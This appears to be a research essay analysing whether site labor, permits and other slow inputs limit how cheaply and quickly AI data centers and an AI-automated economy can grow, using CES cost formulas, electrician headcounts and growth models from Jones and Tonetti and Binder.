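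lowest possible new cost / old cost = k·s^(1/(1−σ))

The table shows how many times cheaper the plant can get if the price of slow inputs doesn't change (k = 1).

| Slow share at the start | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 72 | 400 |
| 10% | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 15% | 6.7 | 15 | 44 |
| 20% | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 32% | 3.1 | 5.1 | 9.8 |

A 5% share roughly matches site labor alone in a data center. Land and soft costs bring the share to about 15%, and a gas plant and lines bring it to as much as 20%. The last row counts the whole facility as a slow input, which would be right if transformers, switchgear and chillers didn't get cheaper either. This equipment has become more expensive in recent years, so the last row may describe the near future better than the first. If slow inputs double in price, every figure in the table halves.

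The gains at higher values of σ come from using less labor. At the floor, the plant uses s^(σ/(1−σ)) times its original amount of slow inputs. For a 5% share, that is 28% of the original hours if σ is 0.3, and 5% if σ is 0.5. In the fully modular hall that Bontigui and colleagues describe, site hours for the fit-out fall to 38% of the usual number, so 28% is conceivable, but nobody has shown how to build a data center with 5% of the site work.

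Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, derive the same expression for a whole economy. They suppose that AI can cheaply do all but a fraction f of tasks, and that people and equipment can move freely to the tasks that remain. If f is 10% and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold, which matches the second row of the table. They warn that this is a limit that assumes infinite productivity on the automated tasks, and that smaller improvements give much smaller gains.

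For a plant that starts with a 5% slow share, the choice of σ hardly matters until fast inputs are far cheaper than they are now:

| Fast inputs become cheaper by | Years, at a 30% fall a year | Plant cheaper by: σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.1 |
| 100 times | 13 | 17 | 32 | 48 |
| 1,000 times | 19 | 20 | 59 | 156 |

Removing slow inputs also raises the possible gain more when few of them are left. At σ = 0, cutting the slow share from 20% to 17.5% raises the possible gain only from 5-fold to 5.7-fold, but cutting it by the same 2.5 percentage points from 5% doubles the gain from 20-fold to 40-fold. Jones similarly argues that economic growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that hold back everything else.

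### How fast does the share grow?

The ratio of slow to fast costs follows from the same formula:

slow cost / fast cost = s/(1−s) × (k·g)^(1−σ)

If fast inputs get 30% cheaper every year, g grows by a factor of about 1.43 (1/0.7) a year. At σ = 0, a 5% share reaches half the cost in about 8 years and a 15% share in about 5. At σ = 0.3, it takes about 12 and 7 years, respectively.

| Year | 5% at the start, σ = 0 | 15% at the start, σ = 0 | 5% at the start, σ = 0.3 |
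|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 24% | 51% | 16% |
| 10 | 65% | 86% | 39% |
| 15 | 92% | 97% | 69% |

At σ = 0, the labor bill stays the same in dollars, so when labor reaches 65% of a plant's cost, the plant costs one-thirteenth as much as the original.

Rising wages would eventually reverse the fall in cost. Suppose slow inputs become 2% more expensive each year, as in Baumol's example, while fast inputs keep getting 30% cheaper. At σ = 0, a plant that starts with a 5% slow share reaches its lowest cost after about 15 years, at one-fourteenth of the starting cost. After that its cost rises, and the yearly increase approaches 2% because labor makes up almost the whole bill.

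### A megawatt of chips or a unit of computing?

A 30% yearly fall is realistic for the price of computing. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, so the price of a given amount of computing fell by about a third a year. The 90% confidence interval for the performance gain is 36% to 66%, equivalent to a yearly price fall of 26% to 40%. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

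But a gigawatt's worth of chips hasn't become 30% cheaper every year. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 AI computing clusters from 2019 to 2025. For the leading systems, hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year and power needs grew 2.0-fold, so the hardware cost per megawatt fell by only about 5% a year. (The largest in their data, xAI's Colossus, had $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts. That is $23 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch's current $26 billion for servers and networking.)

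The systems also did 1.34 times as much computing per watt each year as the year before. Labor and land scale mainly with megawatts, so more efficient chips need less of both for the same computing. At that rate, site labor per unit of computing falls by 25% a year, even if crews never work any faster. The drift calculation above left this saving out because it held labor per unit of computing constant while the price of computing fell, which would be correct only if chips got cheaper without becoming more efficient.

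The table repeats the case of a 5% slow share with a fixed recipe. The last row also lets the facility's equipment scale with megawatts, starting from Epoch's split of 68% for IT and 32% for the facility.

| Assumption | Site labor's share after 10 years | Computing cheaper by |
|---|---|---|
| Labor per unit of computing stays the same | 65% | 13 times |
| Labor per unit of computing falls 25% a year | 9% | 34 times |
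| All facility costs per unit of computing fall 25% a year | 7% | 28 times |

In the second row, labor takes about 46 years to reach half the cost instead of eight. In the third row, labor's share stays small, but the whole facility's share grows from 32% to 47% because chips still get cheaper a little faster than the facility.

A plant's cost shares are the same whether costs are measured per megawatt or per unit of computing, because both measures divide the same total cost. The shares change only when the price of chips per watt changes relative to the price of labor per watt. In the second row, chips get about 6% cheaper per watt each year, and that small difference causes all of the drift in the shares. The choice of unit does affect the cost floor, which stays constant per megawatt but falls by a quarter every year per unit of computing, as long as chips keep becoming more efficient.

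The change in labor's share is hard to predict because it depends on the gap between two uncertain trends, growth in performance per dollar and growth in performance per watt. At Epoch's central estimates of 49% a year per dollar and 34% a year per watt, labor goes from 5% to half the cost in about 28 years. At the top of Epoch's range, it takes 14. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* finds that efficiency improves faster for the best individual chips. If that rate applied to whole data centers and performance per dollar grew at the bottom of Epoch's range, labor's share would fall.

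Better software also reduces the slow inputs, such as labor, needed for each result. Erdil and Besiroglu cite one estimate that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months, and another that it halved every 16 months. Labor per result therefore falls faster than labor per unit of computing.

None of these savings has reduced the total amount of construction work, because developers use them to run more AI. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If those chips do 1.34 times as much computing per watt each year, the megawatts needed to run them grow by almost 90% a year. Demand for electricians grows at the same rate unless builders use fewer hours of their work per megawatt.

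### The weak-link models

The idea behind the CES formula comes from models in which production needs many different tasks and the weakest one limits the result. With two tasks, output is:

Y = [Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task done. At σ = 0.5, output is 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If both amounts are 1, output is one half. If a machine then does an infinite amount of the first task, output rises only to 1, because the amount of the second task is still 1.

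Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use this structure to connect automation with Baumol's cost disease. In their model, machines' share of income rises as they take over more tasks. But the output of automated tasks also becomes cheaper, and because σ is below 1, people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, which reduces the share. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year until almost none are left for people, yet machines' share of income settles at around one third because the few remaining human tasks are expensive enough to account for the other two thirds.

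Aghion and colleagues also describe an alternative explanation by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. If people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, the machines' share can stay constant even without falling prices.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fit a model of this kind to American data. In the model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once they become cheaper for that task. Across the private business sector, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that freezing the list of automated tasks in 1950 would have removed 87% of the productivity growth since then, even if machines had kept improving.

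Their automation rates can be compared with what construction would need. Suppose again that fast inputs get 30% cheaper a year and σ is 0.3. To stop the slow share from growing at all, machines would have to take over about a fifth of the remaining slow work every year. With the labor saved by more efficient chips, about 4% a year would be enough. Jones and Tonetti put the historical rate at 1.7% for private business as a whole and 4.2% for computer and electronics manufacturing. (They don't report a figure for construction. They also got these rates by asking ChatGPT to list each industry's tasks and judge when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement".)

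### How good is the evidence for σ = 0.3?

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They cite a meta-analysis with a mean estimate of 0.3 for the elasticity between capital and labor, and newer studies with estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because the measured elasticity includes firms' decisions to automate more tasks when wages rise. Substitution must be harder when the set of automated tasks is fixed.

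Erdil and Besiroglu prefer higher values, using a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labor. They think that only values below about a third would prevent AI automation from causing a massive increase in output. Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 is just below that threshold. Part of this disagreement is about what σ should include. Someone who models automation separately needs the lower value to avoid counting it twice, while the higher values suit a calculation like the cost formula above, where σ must cover every way a builder might adapt.

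Jones and Tonetti's second piece of evidence is the share of American business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are now everywhere. Jones explains that "rapid price declines dominate". If σ were above 1, the falling price should have raised the share.

The decline supports a σ below 1 but is too small to establish 0.3 on its own. Suppose computing became 10% cheaper a year relative to everything else for 25 years. With σ at 0.3 and no new uses for computers, their share would have dropped from 4.3% to about 0.7%. A drop to 3.0% would fit a σ of about 0.86. The chart is also consistent with a low σ if computers kept taking over new work, which is how Jones and Tonetti's model would explain the decline.

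The chart is also a poor guide to the AI boom. Adjusted for inflation, spending on the AI chips that Epoch tracks rose from under $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while computing became much cheaper. At least for now, buyers are finding new uses for computing faster than its price is falling.

Neither range clearly applies to a building site. Extra GPUs can't do electrical work, so σ between chips and electricians is probably close to 0. A factory-built power room does replace site labor, so σ between such equipment and electricians could be well above 0.3, but no purchase can replace a zoning decision. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges a similar problem. It uses one fixed number for how well AI and human labor work together or replace each other, but notes that the real patterns are probably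 much richer and change over time.

### Does a fixed list of tasks understate substitution?

Critics of Jones and Tonetti accept that weak links limit output but think the model treats them as too permanent. One critic, who heard Jones lecture, objects on the blog Bayesian Investor that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks and extrapolates from a century in which each machine could do only a few things. This critic expects robots that can do general physical labor as well as a typical person by around 2030. The elasticity would then matter little, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy rather than human labor.

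The disagreement includes electrical work. Jones and Tonetti list rewiring a renovated building among the tasks that people will probably still do for several decades. The critic predicts that by about 2030, AI will outperform people at any task on that list that economic growth requires.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests several changes to Jones and Tonetti's model, in which a single stock of ideas improves productivity across all tasks. Real companies would instead aim their research at the bottleneck. If labor is 5% of the cost of a $38 billion data center, eliminating it saves $1.9 billion. If chips later become much cheaper and labor's price stays the same, eliminating labor still saves $1.9 billion, but further cuts in chip prices can save less than before. More research should then go into reducing site work.

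Coey also questions the assumption that labor and machines are perfect substitutes within each task. If they complement each other instead, better equipment could help each electrician get more done without replacing anyone. He also suggests treating AI systems as a separate group of digital workers, which applies more to design and permit applications than to pipefitting. Coey admits that building a model with these changes would be far harder than suggesting them.

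Jones and Tonetti answer the complaint about the fixed list by treating inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. In a weak-link model, adding a new essential task can reduce output because it is one more thing that can hold up production. Farmers have always tilled soil, first by hand, later with an ox and plow, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. Similarly, the model can include a factory-built power room as a new way of wiring a building. The fixed list is therefore less restrictive than it sounds. The more important assumption is that machines will take over the remaining tasks in roughly the same pattern as in the past.

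In their own simulations, the outcome depends heavily on how fast machines improve. If machines improve as they have across private business, annual economic growth reaches only about 2.5% by 2075. If they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Because both simulations use a σ of 0.3, the difference supports the critics' view that the elasticity alone doesn't determine the outcome, though it doesn't show that robots will be ready by 2030. For site work, the only large saving already on the market comes from modular construction, which moves the work to a factory where people still do much of it.

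### Why haven't the shares of chips and tools fallen?

IT equipment's share of data center costs has stayed about the same or risen since 2020. If it had started at 68% that year and the equipment had become 30% cheaper per watt every year, the share would have fallen to 20% by 2026. Chipmakers have delivered most of their progress as more computing per chip instead of lower prices. Epoch AI calculates that one of Nvidia's GB300 processors costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but has about 200 times the performance.

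Bernstein's two estimates show that the total cost of computing can fall while the IT share rises. The last column halves the Vera Rubin costs because a gigawatt of those racks does about twice as much computing.

| $ billion | Blackwell, 1 GW | Vera Rubin, 1 GW | Vera Rubin, for the same computing as 1 GW of Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT equipment | 20.2 | 32.3 | 16.2 |
| Facility | 14.8 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
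| Total | 35.0 | 47.3 | 23.7 |
| IT share | 58% | 68% | 68% |

The same computing costs a third less than before, and its facility cost has halved.

The cost of the facility also helps explain why Nvidia can charge so much for an efficient chip. Matching the computing output of one gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks would take two gigawatts of Blackwell racks and cost $70 billion. A buyer who needs that much computing saves money with Vera Rubin as long as its racks cost less than $55 billion, because the buyer avoids building a second facility. Competition and bargaining determine how much of that saving Nvidia keeps. When construction or power becomes more expensive, efficient chips become more valuable, so some of the money that seems to go to slow inputs can end up in the chipmaker's profits.

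Fab tools follow a similar pattern. Each generation fits more transistors on a wafer instead of processing the same wafer for less money. Spending on tools and buildings has grown together, but the cost of both per transistor has fallen sharply.

Jones and Tonetti's results suggest that automation has helped to keep the machines' share high in the factories that make computers and chips. In American computer and electronics manufacturing, capital earned 46% of income in 2017. They calculate that it would have earned at most 3% if machines had taken over no new tasks since 1987, because the machines' work would have become much cheaper. The 3% figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers, and it rises to roughly 15% if the automation rate in their formula is halved. Capital's income also includes profits and the return on buildings, so it differs from the tools' share of a fab's cost.

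At current wages, site labor would become half of a data center's cost only if everything else in the plant became 15 to 30 times cheaper per watt. The hardware in the leading AI clusters got only about a quarter cheaper per watt over the six years Pilz and colleagues studied, and facility equipment has recently become more expensive.

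## When does a small cost share understate the constraint?

A cost share is a fair guide to an input's importance as long as builders can buy more of the input at close to today's price. The cost calculations so far assumed they could. If the supply of a slow input is fixed, that input can stop output from growing even if its cost share is only 5%, however cheap the machines become.

The production version of the CES formula shows why:

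output = [s·h^(−(1−σ)/σ) + (1−s)·m^(−(1−σ)/σ)]^(−σ/(1−σ))

Here h and m are the quantities of slow and fast inputs, as multiples of what builders use today, so output starts at 1. As before, s is the slow inputs' share of cost and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is below 1, the term containing m shrinks to nothing as machines become unlimited. With h held at 1, what remains is:

highest possible output = (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ))

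| Slow share at the start | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 3.6 | 20 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 15% | 1 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 1 | 2.0 | 5 |

These ceilings are far lower than readers might expect from the earlier cost floors. At σ = 0.3, a plant with a 5% slow share can become 72 times cheaper if wages stay the same, so a fixed budget buys 72 times as many plants. Slow inputs then take up nearly the whole budget, up from a twentieth, so builders need 20 times as many electricians. If no more electricians are available, output rises only 3.6-fold (72 divided by 20).

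Output here means plants, or gigawatts, rather than computing power.

### Small changes and large ones

Hulten's theorem gives economists a formal reason to trust cost shares. Under the theorem, when the productivity of one part of an economy changes by a small percentage, total output changes by that percentage multiplied by the part's spending as a share of GDP. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example in which a technology that accounts for 20% of spending becomes 10% less productive, and total output falls by about 2%.

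The theorem works because people have already arranged production as cheaply as they can. If electricians become 1% more productive, builders save 1% of what they spend on electricians. Builders might also rearrange the work, but a small rearrangement saves almost nothing more when the original arrangement was already close to the cheapest. The saving therefore doesn't depend on the details of the production process, including σ.

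Those details matter for large changes. This table shows how much output falls when some of the slow inputs disappear, using the formula above with a 5% slow share and a fixed number of machines.

| Cut in slow inputs | Cut × cost share | Loss at σ = 0.5 | Loss at σ = 0.3 | Loss at σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 10% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 5% | 8% | 50% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 31% | 65% | 90% |
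| 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The cost share gives a nearly correct estimate of the loss from a 10% cut unless σ is zero, but it understates the loss from a 90% cut by a factor of 14 when σ = 0.3.

David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended Hulten's theorem to such large changes in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). Allowing for these effects almost triples their estimate of the damage the 1970s oil shocks did to world output. They also connect the result to Baumol's cost disease. Slow-growing sectors took a larger share of American sales between 1948 and 2014, which reduced total productivity growth over those years by 20 percentage points.

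EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* compares Walmart with the whole US electricity industry, each with sales of roughly 3% of GDP. Losing much of the electricity supply would do far more damage than a similar loss at Walmart, because shoppers can go to another store, while few businesses can run without power. Hulten's theorem doesn't capture this difference because it weights both by their sales share. A large cut in electricity would also do more harm than an equal increase in supply would do good.

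A large shock changes the cost shares, and that change is a better measure of the damage than the original share. NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* gives oil as an example. When oil becomes scarce and users can't easily replace it, they spend more of their income on it. In the table's example with σ = 0.3, halving the number of electricians raises their share of cost from 5% to 21% and their pay almost eightfold.

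Pay on American data center sites is only about 30% higher than on other construction projects. At σ = 0.3, that premium means builders use about 8% fewer hours per plant than they would at normal wages, which would be a real but mild shortage. This inference is shaky, though, because contractors may respond to a shortage by delaying projects rather than giving raises they can't reverse later.

Even experts who agree on the theory can disagree about a particular shortage. In *What if?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues estimated that stopping energy imports from Russia would reduce Germany's GDP by 0.5% to 3%. In *The “Baqaee-Farhi approach” and a Russian gas embargo*, Geerolf argues that their methods were strongly biased towards small effects. Russia cut off most of its pipeline gas in 2022, and Germany's economy stagnated but didn't collapse. This is an imperfect test, because Germany had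 months to fill its storage and found other suppliers. Outside supply also matters a great deal in construction, because a region can bring in electricians from elsewhere more easily than a whole country can.

### How many gigawatts can the electricians build?

The investment firm Goldman Sachs Alternatives makes a strong version of the argument that a small share can understate a constraint. *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can’t be vibe-coded away* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the firm's estimate that power, grid equipment, cooling and related services account for about 10% of AI-related earnings but 100% of the chokepoints. The 100% figure is an exaggeration, since memory chips are scarce too, and Goldman recommends investing in the companies that supply the supposed chokepoints. A headcount is a better test of whether workers are about to run out.

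Building a gigawatt of data center takes 6,000 to 10,000 worker-years, including about 2,500 to 3,300 from electricians. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and just over eight million construction workers. If they all built nothing but data centers, there would be enough construction workers to complete roughly 800 to 1,300 gigawatts a year, but only enough electricians for about 240 to 320.

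| Share of US electricians on data centers | Electricians | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40,000 | 12–16 |
| 15% | 120,000 | 36–48 |
| 25% | 200,000 | 60–80 |
| 100% | 800,000 | 240–320 |

The 38 gigawatts of data center capacity that SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027 would take 95,000 to 125,000 electricians working for a year, or 12% to 16% of the national total. With CSIS's much lower estimate of electricians' hours, the share would be about 4%. New power plants and power lines need additional electricians.

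Data centers could never employ every electrician, because houses still need wiring and factories still need repairs. Many electricians also have no experience with high-voltage equipment or don't want to live away from home for a year. A quarter of all electricians is a generous upper limit, and it would allow 60 to 80 gigawatts of new data center capacity a year.

Construction could reach that limit quickly. Sales of AI chips imply that the power needed to run them worldwide is growing by almost 90% a year. If American construction grew that fast from 38 gigawatts in 2027, it would need about a quarter of the country's electricians in 2028 and all of them in about 2030.

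Money might run out around the same time. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 240 to 320 gigawatts would cost $9 trillion to $12 trillion a year, roughly a third of American GDP. Even 60 to 80 gigawatts would cost $2.3 trillion to $3.0 trillion, at least three times what Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together plan to spend on all capital projects in 2026. So the headcount shows that the present growth rate can't last many years without a change in how companies build, but it doesn't show that electricians are the tightest limit.

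Working 60 hours a week instead of 40 increases the supply of labor hours by 50%, enough for about eight months of growth at 90% a year. Fully modular construction cuts the hours licensed electricians spend on the fit-out by about 85%, enough for roughly three years of that growth.

Training adds workers slowly. Lichtenberg reports that employers advertised nearly 600,000 jobs in the major skilled trades last year, while about 150,000 people entered through apprenticeships. Employers also advertise when someone changes jobs, so an advertised job isn't necessarily a shortage. Each additional 10,000 electricians would allow another three to four gigawatts a year, but data centers also compete with utilities for electricians. Goldman estimates that the power industry will need about 760,000 more workers by 2030, including 207,000 in transmission and distribution jobs that take three or four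 years of training.

Reaching the limit would slow the growth of computing without stopping it. Suppose the United States builds its maximum of 70 gigawatts every year. Chips would still do about 34% more computing per watt each year, so the computing power in each year's new data centers would double every 28 months, compared with every nine months at the current 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales. Companies can also put new chips into old buildings, which takes far less site labor, so total computing power could grow somewhat faster than this.

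### A refused permit

A permit costs almost nothing, but a site that doesn't get one produces no computing. In the formula, this is the 100% cut in the last row of the earlier table, where the loss is total at every σ below 1. The price of a permit also can't reflect how scarce permits are, because a developer whose application fails usually has no legal way to outbid another developer.

The loss to the industry is much smaller if the developer can build somewhere else. More chips can't make up for a missing permit, but a permit from another suitable county can. A developer who considers ten counties, each with only a 50% chance of approving the project, has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one approval. A power line that has to cross ten counties needs approval from all of them. Even if each has a 95% chance of approving its section, the chance that all ten do is only 60%.

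Both calculations assume that each county decides independently. A national backlash would make counties more likely to refuse at the same time, which would hurt the data center developer most. But so far, local moratoria have delayed very little construction.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the American grantmaker Coefficient Giving, thinks that even national bans on automated factories would fail. He argues that if one state refused the factories, they would be built in a neighboring state, and that a country that refused them would fall behind its rivals. Even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from going ahead.

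Binder's argument is convincing for plants that many places could host. It is weaker for the most advanced fabs, which only a few companies can run, and for data centers that would have to leave the country, because the American government restricts exports of the best AI chips. Moving also takes time, since a developer in a new county has to find land and power again and rejoin the queue for a grid connection. If every project lost a year, the industry could keep its growth rate, but at 90% growth it would have only about half the capacity at any given date that it would have had without the delay.

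### How fast could a fully automated economy grow?

Some researchers expect AI to remove the labor limit by operating robots that can do any physical job. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's series on the online forum LessWrong, estimates how fast the economy could then grow. It assumes that AI can do all human work but production methods otherwise stay the same.

He uses American input-output tables with 398 industries, the same kind of table that traces embodied labor through a supply chain. To these he adds data on the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. In symbols, the calculation is:

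x = Ax + Dx + gKx

- x is the list of every industry's output.
- A is the grid of what industries buy from each other.
- D is what they need to replace worn-out equipment.
- K is the stock of buildings and machines each industry needs per dollar of yearly output.
- g is the growth rate.

In the equation, all output goes to suppliers, repairs or new capacity, and none is consumed. The solution is the fastest growth possible with all industries growing at the same rate. For example, a one-industry economy that spent 60 cents of each dollar of output on inputs and repairs could reinvest the other 40 cents. If it needed 80 cents of equipment per dollar of yearly output, it could grow by 0.40 / 0.80, or 50% a year. With continuous compounding, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, which is 1.4 years in this example.

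Binder calculates that if labor were free and factories kept their present hours, output would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years. Replacing workers with $30,000 robots and the computers to run them lowers the rate only to 0.56. Robots can work day and night, and if every plant did so, the rate would be 0.79 and output would double in about 11 months. If the robots and computing cost ten times as much, output would take 1.5 years to double.

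In an economy that reproduces itself as fast as possible, construction would rise from today's 4.7% of output to 19.5% and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, while data centers would be only 0.5%. Construction would be the largest expense, so any limit on it would affect such an economy badly.

Demand for data center power is already growing 90% a year. That is a continuous rate of about 0.64, which falls between Binder's growth rates for an automated economy with present working hours and with round-the-clock work. Developers manage this growth today by drawing workers and equipment from a much larger economy. Binder's rates are for the whole economy, which can't draw them from anywhere else.

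It would also take several years to reach that rate, because today's factories make too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out the fastest transition that keeps living standards from falling. Of the essential industries, electricity and other utilities expand most slowly, because power plants need so much capital. The first doubling of utility output takes 2.4 years with plants running day and night and no construction delays, or about four years with realistic delays for a robot workforce. It takes 6.7 years if the economy saves only 30% of its income and new capital takes a year to come into use.

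### What construction lags do to the growth rate

A factory that takes two years to build uses up steel and labor for two years before it makes anything. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows the effect with a one-industry model. Suppose capital would grow at rate g₀ if it came into use immediately, but it actually takes τ years. The amount added today then depends on how much capital existed τ years ago, and steady growth at rate g has to satisfy:

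g = g₀·e^(−gτ)

Faster growth makes the past economy smaller relative to today's, so the same delay slows growth more. Better machines also raise growth much less when the delay is long. Doubling g₀ from 1 to 2 doubles the growth rate if there is no delay, but raises it only from 0.43 to 0.60 if the delay is two years.

This table starts from Binder's rate of 0.79. In his results, only buildings and other structures arrive late, and they make up about half of all capital. The last two columns apply the one-industry formula to all capital.

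| Lag, years | Growth rate, structures late | Doubling time, years | Growth rate, all capital late | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| 4 | – | – | 0.27 | 2.6 |

The lag is about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually, some of them shortly before the building is finished. A fab that takes 24 months to build in the United States therefore has a lag of about one year, plus the time needed to get its tools working. Binder thinks robot crews could finish most buildings in three to six months. His central case for round-the-clock work includes a six-month lag for structures, more expensive mining and a switch away from fossil fuels. In that case, the growth rate is 0.59 per year and the doubling time is 1.2 years. If people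 also consume part of the output, doubling takes about 2.2 years.

Waiting for approvals is different, because the developer hasn't yet spent much. In a steady economy, a company can cope with a four-year approval process by applying four years early, but in an economy that doubles every year, it would have to apply now for 16 times as much capacity as it is building today. Officials would have to judge those applications long before anyone needed the plants, and speculative requests already overload the queue in Texas. If companies waited to apply until they had the materials ready, approval time would count in full, as in the table's last row.

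Binder's main results leave out most of this. Input-output tables list goods that industries produce, so an economy in the model can't run out of land or permission to build. In the third part of the series, he estimates that better production methods could raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2, but that estimate assumes AI eliminates all regulatory delay. Forethought, a research group that interviewed him, describes the roughly annual doubling as holding even under heavy regulation. That claim is too strong if regulation delays every project by several years. But by the one-industry formula, an economy with a four-year wait for all capital would still double every 2.6 years, far faster than any large economy has ever grown. Regulators would have to keep refusing projects, not just delay them, to hold growth near its present rate.

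### When some tasks still need people

If robots can't do everything, the people they replace can move to the remaining work. Binder calculates that if humans must still do one task in 20, output can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. This holds even at σ = 0, where the fixed-supply ceiling for a 5% share allows no growth. The results differ because the ceiling applies when only today's electricians can do electrical work, while Binder assumes everyone else can switch to it.

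The better assumption depends on the time available. About one in 200 American workers is an electrician, so moving another 1% of the workforce into the trade would triple the number of electricians. But apprenticeships last four or five years, and if output doubled every year, it would grow 20-fold in just over four years. Licensing rules also limit who may do the work. The supply of electricians is close to fixed over one or two years but could become very large over ten.

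*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* accepts that the task with the slowest productivity growth sets the economy's long-run growth rate, but argues that partial automation can still cause a temporary period of much faster growth. Twenty-fold growth would count as such a period. Binder expects AI to have automated the last tasks by the time the period ends, which is plausible but is a forecast about technology that his tables can't support.

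AI might also help people work faster before robots are ready. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) imagine manual workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI system advises them in real time. They estimate a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. More productive workers would double output, better-run companies would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. A tenfold gain in site work would cover nearly four years of growth at 90% a year.

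That estimate looks too high, especially the tripling from better-run companies. Binder finds a much smaller effect in similar manufacturing data. The best tenth of plants produce roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap, because the rest reflects things like pricing and location. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note.

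Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots would initially double in around a year, similar to Binder's result. The most recent doubling worldwide took six years. They expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of the number of robots. They doubt that scarce resources would stop this, since substitutes and better mining have always overcome such limits before. Their historical evidence is about materials, however, and neither substitute materials nor better mining can replace a building permit.

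The results of economic models of AI vary widely with how they represent the slow inputs. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, considers an economy in which some physical tasks always need people. He combines computing and labor with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, so output growth is a weighted average of their growth rates. If labor has a 5% weight and never increases, while computing grows 20% a year, output grows 19% a year, and the effect of labor's small share stays this small indefinitely.

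*GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, is stricter about labor because its σ between tasks is always below 1. But it treats land and natural resources much as Bara treats labor, combining an optional input in fixed supply with everything else at a σ of 1. If this input has a 5% weight and all other inputs increase 1,000-fold, output rises about 700-fold. At σ = 0.3, it would rise only 3.6-fold.

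*GATE* also makes rapid construction more expensive. The cost of adding an amount I to an existing capital stock K is:

cost = I + a·I² / (2K)

The parameter a is measured in years. If it is one year, a company that expands its capital by 10% in a year pays 5% extra, and one that doubles its capital pays 50% extra. This reasonably describes overtime, travel allowances and rushed deliveries, but not a shortage that money can't relieve, because the model allows any pace of construction at a high enough price. Epoch AI lists electricity supply, chipmaking capacity and regulation among the limits that *GATE* doesn't yet fully represent.
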